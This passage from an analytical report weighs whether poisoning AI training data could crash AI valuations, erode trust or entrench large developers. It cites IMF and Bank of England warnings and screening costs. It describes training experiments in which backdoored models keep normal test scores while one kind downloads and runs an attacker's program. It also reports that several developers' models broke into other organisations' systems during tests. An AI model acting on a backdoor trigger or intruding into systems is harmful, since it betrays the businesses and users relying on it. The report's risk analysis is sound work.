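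For this to happen, poison would have to hold back the leaders more than their followers, but both take text from the same web. A follower could reduce its exposure by training on the output of the leaders' models, as long as it didn't also copy the behavior the poison caused. The leaders could also slow down for reasons unrelated to data.

### Warnings about AI valuations

Investors would probably react long before any company ran out of cash. In late 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England warned that markets depend heavily on AI profits that companies haven't made yet.

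Part of the danger comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that promises to buy its products. If a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then falters, the chipmaker loses both the value of its investment and the sales it expected. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue.

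Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have taken on more than $4 trillion in debt and other commitments. The Bank of England says these could come "under strain" if expectations of AI revenue fell, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The IMF's comparable figure is 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, and it warns that the consequences of a correction "could be global", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

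Disappointment can force investors who have borrowed money to sell. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, relays an example from the International Monetary Fund. The hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on AI shares in July, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell.

The best argument that a small campaign could have a large effect is that, if AI companies' valuations rest on expected progress, the campaign only has to lower investors' expectations. A delay of a few months might be enough if investors took it for the start of a permanent slowdown. A convincing rumour of poisoning might have the same effect even if no model had been damaged.

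However, markets this volatile could fall for many reasons other than poisoning, and already have. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November before partly recovering, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a Chinese-language report. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also lists the conflict in the Middle East, higher borrowing costs and worries about government debt as sources of volatility, and finds that the effects on other markets have been limited so far. Anthropic completed its record share sale that same month. Anyone blaming a future crash on poisoning would have to show that the crash wouldn't have happened otherwise.

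The IMF's concerns don't fit poisoning especially well, either. It points to growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected, or bring smaller economic gains. Bad data would initially increase the investment needed, because developers would need more computing to reach the same result. That would reduce their profits but bring chipmakers more orders for as long as investors kept paying.

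A crash in AI shares might not endanger most banks. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that banks' overall capital remained robust in the IMF's test of an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets. But the IMF judged capital to be weak at banks holding 22% of global banking assets, up from 18% in the previous year's test.

### A loss of trust without a loss of capability

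A single serious backdoor could scare customers away even if the models still performed well. In the training experiments, backdoored models kept their ordinary test scores, and one kind of backdoor made a model download and run an attacker's program. If attackers used such a backdoor to steal money or data from thousands of businesses, buyers might stop giving AI agents access to their systems.

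Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also includes weaker public trust among the ways AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

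A loss of trust could quickly reduce Anthropic's revenue, because most of its customers pay according to use and can cut their spending at once. Nearly 12,000 large customers provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If a third of them stopped using its models for three months, Anthropic would lose about a quarter of its revenue for those months, or some $4 billion at the third quarter's level. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle 48% of its sales through their cloud marketplaces, so if all three suspended a model, they could interrupt almost half of its business.

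Unlike an ordinary software bug, poisoning could also affect several developers' models at once. If the developers had trained on the same poisoned pages, their models might share a backdoor, and switching to another supplier wouldn't help.

The events of 2026 nevertheless suggest that trust is harder to damage than this. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue still rose by about half over the same three months. But the victims were mostly outsiders, and customers may be much less forgiving when they lose money themselves.

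Developers could respond quickly to a known backdoor by blocking the trigger or bringing back an older model, and then train the behaviour out. They would find it harder to convince customers that the model had no other backdoors, since a search from outside can't cover all possible triggers. A regulator might ban AI agents from banks or hospitals until developers could prove there were none, which would take longer than the repair. Even so, a collapse as defined above would require customers to stay away for years from products they had found useful just before the incident. That seems unlikely after one incident, and more plausible after several at different companies.

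### Who would suffer most

Large developers are the campaign's main target and the best equipped to withstand it. The hypothetical $15 million for screening 15 trillion tokens is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, but more than five times the $2.75 million that the Olmo 3 team gives as the computing cost of its largest reasoning model. The price of screening depends on the amount of text, not on the developer's income, so it would burden small developers more.

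Open-data projects have an additional problem because they publish their filters and finished datasets, which a private company can keep secret. An attacker can test poison against the filters in advance and see afterwards what got through. Open datasets also generally can't include text that a publisher has licensed to one customer, and they lose material whenever a website owner blocks all crawlers.

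Poisoning could therefore entrench the firms that campaigners most want to hurt. If open web text became unreliable, a company with Anthropic's reserves could spend $1 billion a year on licensed books, journals and news, which would be less than 1% of the cash it held in June. Exclusive licences would also keep that text from its competitors. This is an argument from costs, and it would be wrong if licensed text were a poor substitute for the web, or if old archives remained good enough for everyone.

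Sharing datasets and models could offset some of the advantage. If one organisation cleans a public dataset, every small developer can benefit, and a government or charity could afford $15 million. Small companies can also avoid pretraining by building on open-weight models, although they would inherit any poison in those models.

Users would have the least protection. A developer can go back to an older model after discovering that its new one gives a wrong drug dose or writes insecure code, but the people who relied on the answer have already acted on it.
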